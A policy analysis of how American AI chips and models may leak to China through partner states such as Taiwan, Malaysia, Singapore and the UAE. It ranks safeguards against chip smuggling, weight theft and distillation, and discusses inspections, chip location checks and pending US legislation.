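States that Washington counts as partners get American chips and models legally, so a threat model for them should start with the misuse of technology already in the country, often in large amounts, rather than with a break-in. A dealer, a cloud customer or a ministry may misuse it, with or without the government's knowledge. The threat model for a partner state therefore needs a row for each of five paths.

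| Path | Best public case | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Re-exporting chips | An Indian company sent AI servers to Russia in 2024 | Trade records reported by Bloomberg |
| Hosting a rival's computing | Chinese engineers carried training data to rented servers in Malaysia in 2025 | One *Wall Street Journal* report |
| Weak enforcement | In mid-2026 Taiwan did not treat unauthorised AI chip exports to China as a crime | Well established |
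| Spying for itself | Former American intelligence staff supplied hacking services to a company in the UAE | A 2021 settlement with the Justice Department; no public case involves frontier AI |
| Changing alignment after delivery | Iran kept 79 American F-14 fighters after its 1979 revolution | Well established, but only an analogy; no public case involves AI hardware |

Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian drug company, had shipped 1,111 Dell servers worth $300 million to Russia in five months. That is $270,000 each, a plausible price for a server with eight H100s. If every server held eight chips, Russia received nearly 8,900 chips, more than twice the number in the three Yandex supercomputers. India enforces other countries' sanctions only if the United Nations has adopted them, so the sale was apparently legal there.

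### Transit and hosting states

Chips pass through Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan, India and Vietnam on their way to other buyers, or run in data centres there. C4ADS traced its 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and Megaspeed is based in Singapore. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and assembles many of the servers.

Taiwan has tightened its export rules in stages. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to a list of companies that its exporters need permission to supply. A year later, sending AI chips to other Chinese buyers without approval was still not a crime, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align with* (2026). American law banned such sales, but Taiwanese prosecutors can't charge anyone under it.

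*Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including employees of Nvidia and Supermicro, with using false paperwork to send 74 servers to China through Japan and Indonesia. Customs officers seized another 56 servers before they left Taiwan. At eight chips each, the 74 servers held about 590 Nvidia B300s. Because the charges concern the paperwork, an exporter who had declared the same servers honestly might have committed no crime in Taiwan.

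The smuggling cases gave Taiwan a reason to tighten its export controls, and in October the government said it would add AI servers and the latest chips to its control list. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said some controls would match American ones because Taiwan had "made quite some commitments" in a trade agreement with the United States. That agreement, signed in February, cut US tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent.

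*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry also plans to align its rules with the American Foreign Direct Product Rule, which Washington uses to control goods made abroad with American technology. But on 6 December the ministry was still studying the wider controls and discussing them with companies, so a threat model shouldn't list them as in force.

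The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with* (2026) reports that Taiwan's leaders are uncomfortable restricting the industry that made the country's stock market the fifth largest in the world. The main index fell 5.1 percent on 7 December, the first trading day after Nvidia disclosed that it was re-evaluating some shipments in Taiwan. Nvidia also delayed its quarterly report and disclosed a board investigation in the same filing, so export controls were only one possible cause of the fall.

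Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice to export or transship high-performance American AI chips. The permit covers chips that leave the country, but not the use of chips inside it. In March 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each to train models on about 300 rented servers. No controlled chip crossed a border, and monitoring for large internet transfers would have missed the data because the engineers carried it in their luggage.

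BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the American rule of November 2026, targets this kind of hosting but exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what people see. ByteDance could therefore keep using chips in Malaysia to rank videos. The same chips can train a language model, and an inspector at the site couldn't tell which job they were doing without records of the software and workloads.

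Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth $390 million. As in Taiwan, the alleged crime is lying rather than exporting. Singapore's government said in November 2026 that it doesn't condone companies using their links to the country to evade other states' export controls, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The government also asked Washington to give Singaporean companies "trusted access."

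Trade figures can make chip smuggling through Singapore look worse than it is. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed 18 percent of its revenue to customers there, but shipments there accounted for less than 2 percent. Many companies handle their invoices in Singapore and take delivery elsewhere, so the gap between the two figures does not measure smuggling.

Vietnam introduced a general system of strategic trade controls in October 2025. India appears to have announced no new controls on AI chips. The November rule does not include either country among the five with a higher risk of diversion, although C4ADS found shipments through both. Vietnam has long been in a group of countries for which the United States already requires chip licences, but most buyers in India don't need one.

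The main dispute is over what these governments owe Washington. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. But a government may fail to stop smuggling because it doesn't want to, because its laws don't cover the conduct, or because it has too few inspectors. Taiwan's problem in 2026 was at least partly a gap in its law, so it would have been a mistake to punish it for tolerating evasion. Pressing it to change the law seems to be working.

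### The Gulf agreements and G42

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy, and want to become centres of AI computing. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the full 500,000 would equal two-thirds of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of 2025.

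G42's past ties to China are the main reason for suspicion. The company, chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, worked with the Chinese genetics firm BGI during the pandemic, used Huawei equipment and owned shares in ByteDance. In January 2024 the House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate these ties. G42 said it was cutting them, sold its Chinese investments and began replacing Chinese hardware. That April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement worked out with the American and Emirati governments. There appears to be no public evidence that G42 has sent American AI chips to China.

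Washington has since loosened its terms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. On 10 July 2026 it dropped the licence requirement altogether for the Emirati government, for G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and for eight American companies including Microsoft and OpenAI (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration*, 2026).

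| Public term | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 35,000 chips for G42 in 2025; no limit stated in the 2026 rule | 35,000 chips for Humain in 2025; Nvidia announced plans for several hundred thousand over five years |
| Ownership | G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again | None published; the state's investment fund owns Humain |
| Investment | The UAE promises matching investment in American AI infrastructure | General investment pledges |
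| Security | "Rigorous" security and reporting in the 2025 licence, details unpublished | The same |
| Inspection | An American export control officer in the country; no published schedule | No published schedule |

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status, with AI Chip Access Limited to* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define what it means to become an American company, which leaves the ownership condition unclear. In September G42 was in early talks about selling a majority stake to American investors or setting up a new entity in the United States, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026). An American majority owner with real control would give US courts and auditors much more reach, but a new American holding company might change little if the same people in Abu Dhabi still decided who used the chips.

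Would these terms reveal a breach? Suppose that someone removes 1,000 chips from a site that should have 35,000. An inspector who checks 100 positions at random finds at least one missing with a probability of

1 − (34,000 ÷ 35,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 94%

At a site with 500,000 chips, the same check would succeed only 18 percent of the time. A one-gigawatt data centre, like the first stage of the five-gigawatt cluster planned in Abu Dhabi, could hold about that many if each chip needed two kilowatts including cooling. The inspector would have to check about 1,400 positions to bring the success rate back to 94 percent. Both figures assume that the inspector can recognise dummy servers like those alleged in the Supermicro case.

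Renting out computing power is harder to catch because the chips stay where they should be. Critics of the UAE deal mostly fear this kind of breach. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports their warning that G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing. The November rule limits Chinese customers to about 330 B200s, and to fewer of the more powerful GB300s. G42 could exceed that limit with less than 1 percent of a 35,000-chip allotment.

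Such a rental would still be illegal without a licence. The July rule leaves in place the end-use restrictions in part 744 of the American export regulations, which include the November limit on renting to Chinese companies. An exporter who knows that G42 will rent more than the limit to a Chinese company therefore needs a licence, even though G42 is an approved buyer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the limit also covers a later change of use. But a shell company in a third country could hide the customer's Chinese owner from the exporter and perhaps from G42.

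The published terms would therefore probably reveal a large physical theft if inspections were frequent and thorough, but not a concealed rental. The unpublished terms may be better. According to Morgan Lewis, some Emirati companies have developed compliance systems to meet American requirements for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion. These systems could expose a hidden tenant if they give American officials customer records and usage logs, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

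Dropping licences also removes a source of information, because a licence application shows the government the buyer, quantity and intended use before anything ships. BIS expects about 50 fewer applications a year. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) quotes a former Commerce official who said there would no longer be room for debate within the administration over companies like G42.

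The UAE is now the only member of its US country group that doesn't belong to the multilateral regimes in which governments coordinate their export controls. BIS justifies the UAE's new status by citing the country's own controls, its investments and its help in the campaign against Iran. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security, Core42* (Combs, 2026), Core42's chief executive says the new status will strengthen AI security, but the company benefits directly from it. Senator Elizabeth Warren objects that the Emirati royal behind G42 secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. That is a reason to examine how Washington reached its decision, but it isn't evidence that G42 diverted anything.

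Saudi Arabia hasn't received the same status, though Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become a template for other Gulf states. Alibaba and Huawei both run cloud services in the kingdom. The state oil company Aramco said in early 2025 that it was running DeepSeek's model in its data centre. A Saudi threat model should therefore cover Chinese suppliers' access to buildings, networks and staff as well as the chips.

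### Allies with technology of their own

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel make or design things that the United States can't easily replace. They can leak their own technology as well as America's, and their governments decide what their companies may sell.

| Ally | What is at stake | Government action in 2025 and 2026 | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | Extended licensing to more measuring equipment; took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia | Sales and servicing of older machines in China |
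| Japan | Chipmaking machines and chemicals | Added chip-related items to its export controls | How far to follow Washington when China can retaliate |
| South Korea | Fast memory for AI chips; large factories in China | Prosecuted alleged leaks; sought American permission to keep supplying the factories | Whether the factories in China can be upgraded |
| Britain | Chip design, researchers and early access to frontier models | Tested unreleased models; signed a technology agreement with Washington | Whether American cooperation will last |
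| Israel | Chip and network design, cyber tools | Signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains | How far to limit Chinese investment and trade |

An ally that acts against a Chinese company may face retaliation from China. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of decisions at Nexperia, saying that its management under a Chinese owner threatened the supply of chips and know-how in Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch suspended their order in November. Nexperia makes simple chips, not AI processors, but a government deciding whether to restrict ASML further will consider the risk of similar retaliation.

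South Korea has to protect its companies' secrets from China while asking the United States each year to let those companies' factories in China keep running. Samsung and SK Hynix, its two big memory makers, long had standing American permission to send equipment to these factories. Washington announced in August 2025 that it would end this permission, then granted licences for one year at a time.

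Britain's exposure is unusual because its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before their release, which gives it access to models and findings that most governments lack. A threat model should therefore include the institute's staff and computers, though no public case suggests that anyone has stolen a model through it. The clearest precedent for spying by an ally is the case of Jonathan Pollard, an American naval intelligence analyst who received a life sentence in 1987 for spying for Israel. The case predates modern AI and shows only that a close ally may spy on the United States when it badly wants something.

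Israel is also the best precedent for successful American pressure. It sold China Harpy attack drones in the 1990s and later took some back for maintenance. The United States objected to what it saw as an upgrade and restricted defence cooperation in 2005. Israel agreed to consult the United States on such exports and passed a stricter export control law in 2007. The United States had leverage because it provided weapons and cooperation that Israel couldn't get elsewhere. AI chips give it the same kind of leverage as long as nobody else can supply them in quantity.

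### What partners fear from Washington

Partner states can also see the United States as a threat, first because it could cut off their access. Anthropic's foreign customers could not use Fable 5 again until Washington lifted export controls on it. Chip rules have changed just as suddenly. The framework that BIS issued in January 2025 and soon abandoned would have limited how many chips Israel, Switzerland, India and Singapore could import.

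Companies can withdraw access too. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Many people thought Microsoft was right, but other defence ministries could see that a US company was able to switch off part of a close ally's system.

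The second worry is data, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that the company couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. The company also said this had not happened. The legal power matters to a government choosing where to keep tax or health records, even without proof that it has been used.

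American rules can also favour American companies. The November rule's exception for American-owned buyers could give American cloud companies in Thailand an advantage over other data centre operators, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19 could raise* (2026). The exception has a security rationale, since Washington has more power over its own companies, but it also makes the host country more dependent on them, which many partners say they want to avoid.

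### Do strict terms push partners towards China?

Opponents of strict export rules argue that partners who can't get American chips on acceptable terms will buy Chinese ones. An episode in Malaysia gives this some support. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system based on 3,000 Huawei chips, and the minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later. This suggests that some officials were interested in Huawei but reluctant to offend Washington.

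For chips, the main problem with the argument is Huawei's small supply. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the company was offering customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand only a few thousand chips. US officials' upper estimate of Huawei's production that year was less than half of the 500,000 chips a year discussed for the UAE alone. Huawei has probably increased production since, but it also has to supply a Chinese market that is short of good chips.

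G42, by contrast, gave up Chinese hardware and investments to get American technology after American officials made their concern about its Chinese ties plain. It accepted the strict terms because they came with chips. A buyer whose licence is refused or takes a year to arrive has less reason to turn China down. The claim that strictness drives partners away is therefore stronger for caps and delays than for inspections or limits on Chinese customers.

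The argument is also stronger for models. A government worried about losing access to Claude can keep a copy of DeepSeek or Qwen on its own servers. Aramco's use of DeepSeek shows that a partner can use Chinese models while keeping close ties to the United States. Such use transfers no American technology to China, though it may help Chinese developers win customers and influence. An analyst should count it as a commercial loss for American companies and leave it out of the estimate of what China has gained.

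The November rule should provide a better test. If non-American data centre operators in Malaysia and Thailand start ordering Huawei's chips in large numbers while operators in similar countries outside the rule keep buying Nvidia's, the strict terms are probably responsible. If the operators in Malaysia and Thailand instead wait for licences or rent from American companies, the warning was exaggerated, at least while Huawei has so few chips to sell.

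## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

Pressing partner states to change their laws is one of many safeguards, and no government or laboratory has the resources for all of them. A finished threat model helps them decide which to put in place first.

### Ranking the channels

For each possible safeguard, an analyst can estimate

priority = likelihood × gain to the adversary × share the safeguard would prevent ÷ cost

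Likelihood should be a probability, even a rough one. Many organisations instead score each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. That can make a 95 percent chance look only five times as serious as a 1 percent chance.

The chance of detection affects several of these terms. An adversary that expects to be caught may try less often, and a defender who learns of a loss early can limit what the adversary gains from it. Where detection is poor, the defender needs safeguards that work without it, such as a cap on outgoing data.

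The ranking below is a rough judgement from the position of the US government, looking at China over the next year.

| Priority | Channel | Likelihood | Gain to China | Chance of detection | Cost of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chips: smuggled, rented or licensed | Almost certain | High | Perhaps 25% for smuggling, low for hidden rentals, near 100% for licensed sales | Moderate |
| 2 | Theft of weights | Unknown, perhaps 10% | High but usually brief | Low | High |
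| 3 | Distillation | Almost certain | Unknown | High for large campaigns, low for bought transcripts | Low for basic checks |
| 4 | Know-how through people | Almost certain | Moderate and lasting | Low | Low for a few secrets, very high for broad restrictions |

Chips are the first priority because smuggled chips alone may provide a third of China's computing power, and any Chinese laboratory or ministry could benefit from them. Part of the defence also costs the government little, because refusing an export licence requires no inspectors, although it reduces Nvidia's sales.

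Theft of model weights ranks second despite its low assumed likelihood, because it can't be undone, the victim may never notice it, and better security takes years to build. A laboratory that waits for proof before improving its security will start too late.

Distillation is nearly certain to continue, but nobody has published a measurement of how much it improves the models trained with it. Basic account checks are cheap enough to justify without that measurement. The government should ask for a controlled training test before it supports any safeguard that seriously hurts honest customers.

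People rank last because most of their know-how is lawful to share, and broad restrictions could drive talent to China. Protecting a few valuable secrets is still worthwhile.

The order of priority would change for a different adversary or defender. North Korea could run a stolen model on a single server, so limiting its chips would achieve little, and safeguards for weights and hiring should come first. A laboratory has almost no control over chip smuggling, so it should start by protecting its weights.

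### Allowing for substitution

An adversary that loses one channel can move to another. Suppose that smuggled chips provide a third of China's computing power. Halving them removes

1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 17%

If Chinese companies then rent enough computing abroad to replace half of the loss, the net cut is

1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 8%

Epoch AI's range for the smuggled share, 19 to 57 percent, would put the net cut anywhere from 5 to 14 percent.

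China might even replace the whole loss of 330,000 H100-equivalents, half of the estimated 660,000 smuggled. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at the calculations AI uses, so if about 600,000 licensed H200s really were waiting in Hong Kong in November, Beijing could make up the loss by admitting just over half of them.

Limits on renting and licensed sales therefore make action against smugglers more effective. If the November rule reduced the share of lost computing power that China replaces from a half to a quarter, the same action would cut China's computing power by 12.5 percent instead of 8.

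Enforcement also takes time to work, because it stops new chips but leaves those already in China running. Suppose China starts a year with 1.86 million H100-equivalents and would gain 400,000 more through smuggling and 800,000 legally. Halving that year's smuggling would leave China with 6.5 percent less computing power at the end of the year than it would otherwise have had, or about 3 percent less if it made up half the loss by renting.

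To compare chips with stolen weights, an analyst can convert both into time. If better methods reduce the computing a task needs threefold each year, the time to make up for the full 8 percent cut is

12 × ln(1 ÷ 0.917) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.9 months

With sixfold annual progress, it would take about two and a half weeks.

Now suppose that a stolen model would put a state 3.7 months ahead, and that theft has a 10 percent chance of happening. Security that halves the chance prevents an expected gain of

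0.05 × 3.7 ≈ 0.2 months

On these figures, halving smuggling has about five times as much effect. The two would have the same effect if the chance of theft were about 50 percent, or about 25 percent if the thief took the model three months before its release. Public evidence doesn't rule out either figure.

The comparison leaves out discoveries made with the stolen model that would outlast it, such as a weakness in encryption, so it may understate the value of protecting weights. It also ignores any unreleased models that Chinese laboratories have, which would reduce the gain from theft.

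### Safeguards inside the laboratory

The main safeguard for model weights is a higher security level, but this slows researchers down, since isolated networks make it harder to move files, use outside tools or work from home. Security often fails because a copy of the weights was forgotten, or because a control was written into policy but never put in place.

A laboratory can test its safeguards against model theft by hiring a team to try to steal a dummy file the size of its model weights, without warning the security staff. It should record how far the team gets and how long anyone takes to notice. Ten failed attempts would not rule out a weak defence, since one that lets a quarter of attempts succeed would still stop all ten about 6 percent of the time. A state's hackers may also be more skilled than the hired team.

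Laboratories rely on two safeguards to protect know-how: vetting staff and limiting each person's access to the information their work requires. In a company of 2,000, vetting that wrongly flags 2 percent of honest staff would put about 40 innocent people under suspicion, while perhaps finding one spy. Limiting access avoids that problem but slows research, so it suits a few secrets that would stay secret for a long time if they weren't stolen or leaked.

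Compartments tend to fail gradually, as managers add people for convenience. A laboratory can compare the list of people allowed to see a secret with the log of those who opened the files, then remove unused permissions. This doesn't prevent a departing employee from sharing what they remember.

Developers defend against distillation by checking who their customers are and altering what the model returns, as Anthropic does when it summarizes Claude's reasoning. Honest customers lose text that could help them find errors. Some also lose their accounts, because even a good detector can flag ten honest customers for every copier. Copiers may get around the checks by using resellers or buying other people's transcripts.

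A developer can also plant a faint statistical pattern in its model's answers and look for it in a suspected copy. This may help prove copying but doesn't prevent it, and a copier who rewrites the answers may remove the pattern.

The grey-market price is a better measure of success than the number of closed accounts, because copiers open new accounts to replace the closed ones. If access to Claude still sells in China at 70 to 90 percent below the official price, the checks aren't making it scarce.

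### An inspection that checked the wrong thing

Checking serial numbers would not have exposed the alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case, because their labels came from real servers. Inspectors needed to confirm that working chips were there.

Suppose half of the servers in a hall are dummies with genuine labels. An inspector who reads every label will find none of them, but one who switches on five servers at random will find at least one 97 percent of the time. The inspector should choose the servers on the day of the visit and have each run a calculation that only the declared chips could finish within the time allowed.

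The defendants allegedly prepared the dummy servers before a visit, so whether inspectors give advance notice also matters. Inspectors need to return at unpredictable times too, because real servers can be shipped to China after passing an inspection.

All this takes staff. Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before, but that also covers licensing and rule-writing. If an inspector costs $300,000 a year including travel, another hundred would cost $30 million a year, or about 1 percent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

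Informants could be cheaper still. According to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026, which would create a whistleblower incentive programme at BIS. Large smuggling schemes are vulnerable to informants. If 50 people know about a scheme and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. A scheme run by three relatives would be much safer from informants.

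### Checking a chip's location

Inspectors can visit only a few sites, so some lawmakers want chips to confirm where they are. In *ping-based* verification, a server at a known place sends a request and times the chip's reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

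A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in China. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can't make a reply arrive sooner, so the main way to cheat is to extract the chip's key and answer from somewhere closer to the server. A slow reply proves little by itself because a congested network could explain it.

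CSET estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Malaysia. The method also doesn't reveal who is using the chip, so a hidden Chinese tenant would go undetected.

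Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already estimates chips' locations. A small program on the customer's server reports the chips' condition and inventory, and the system combines this with signal delays, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. The software covers more than 100,000 chips.

The tool had been optional, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that buy AI chips and rent them out, to use it. Nvidia's stated aim is to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The company gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

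The requirement has two obvious gaps. A smuggler can disconnect the server or never install the program, so the program will catch smugglers only if somebody investigates chips that don't report. And the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case ordered servers supposedly for its own use, so a requirement limited to neoclouds might not have covered it.

Nvidia has also begun asking neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips, according to a report in The Information summarised in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). This could expose some Chinese tenants, but a tenant using a shell company would be listed under the shell company's name. The requirement also makes honest cloud companies give commercially sensitive information to their main supplier.

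### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

The Chip Security Act would make checking for diversion a legal duty. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. It is now in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, alongside the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. As of 9 December, none of the three acts was law. Last year lawmakers removed a similar measure from the defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

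| Measure in the House text | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require checks that can reveal whether exported chips have gone to forbidden destinations |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment |
| Remote access provision | Make the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of AI chips |

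Chris McGuire, a former White House National Security Council official, told Reuters that lawmakers had softened the MATCH Act but that it would still stop exports of several important tools that China can buy now.

The Chip Security Act may require less than its supporters hope. A June 2026 version published by the House Rules Committee (2026) gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require "reliable verification". An earlier draft allowed site audits, certifications by American-headquartered companies that control the chips, or pings. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims legal expertise, points out that any one of these options would be enough under the March text and that audits need only be "periodic". If Commerce chose announced audits that only compared serial numbers, dummy servers could pass. Stronger mechanisms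 might not become compulsory for about four years, and the Act would not affect chips already in China.

Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether location checks are practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff responded in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nobody put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that location checks are infeasible in general, but the software hasn't had to withstand determined smugglers on a large scale.

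### What controls cost, and the replies

False alarms would burden honest buyers. If a million lawful chips came under the act and 1 percent failed to respond in a given month because of repairs or network faults, their owners would have to explain 10,000 cases. The March text allows time for repairs before anyone must report a failure to BIS. A longer repair period would reduce the paperwork but give smugglers more time.

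Tighter security can also make research less open. If laboratories stop publishing their methods, academics and smaller companies at home also lose access to them. A laboratory can limit this harm by withholding the details that would save a rival the most work and publishing the rest, including its safety research.

Export controls give China more reason to build its own supply. In July, Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese regulators already suspect that American chips contain back doors, and a compulsory location check would strengthen the case for buying from Huawei.

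Supporters of stronger controls reply that location checks could allow more trade. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that without these checks BIS must choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese alternatives and larger exports that smugglers can divert. This argument is persuasive in the case of a Malaysian buyer who would otherwise face a long wait for a licence, but it doesn't address Beijing's suspicion. Supporters can also point out that Beijing restricted imports of H200s even when Washington allowed their export, so looser controls wouldn't end its drive for self-reliance.

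Senator Jim Banks, who leads the AI OVERWATCH Act, cites public opinion. In a survey published on 3 December, 57 percent of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The survey is evidence of political support for the limits, but it doesn't show whether they work.

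### Signs that a threat model is out of date

Each rating in a threat model should have a date and list the facts it depends on. Some reviews can be scheduled now.

| Date | Event | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| From December 2026 | Votes on the defence bill | Licensed chips, rented computing and location checks |
| 20 January 2027 | Jury selection in the OpenAI recording case | Theft of know-how by insiders |
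| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for data centres already above the limit on renting to Chinese companies | Rented computing |
| 6 April 2027 | Deadline for G42 to meet the American ownership condition | Chips in the UAE |
| 1 July 2027 | Anthropic's target for its security improvements | Theft of weights |

Other changes come without warning. A threat model from October 2026 would list large overseas rentals as broadly lawful and Megaspeed and Supermicro as unconnected cases, because it predates the November rule on rentals and the December indictment. A court ruling can also weaken a claim, as when a judge overturned Linwei Ding's espionage convictions.

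A ranking can become outdated without any change in the law if a cheaper route appears. When an open-weight model matches a closed one, there is little reason to steal the closed one. If a smuggled B200 server sells in China for only slightly more than its American price, buyers there have little trouble getting one, regardless of how many smugglers are arrested. A rising premium may mean that enforcement is working, but stronger demand could also cause it.

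A fall in the number of known smuggling cases is hard to interpret. Smuggling may have slowed, or smugglers may have found a route that nobody is watching.
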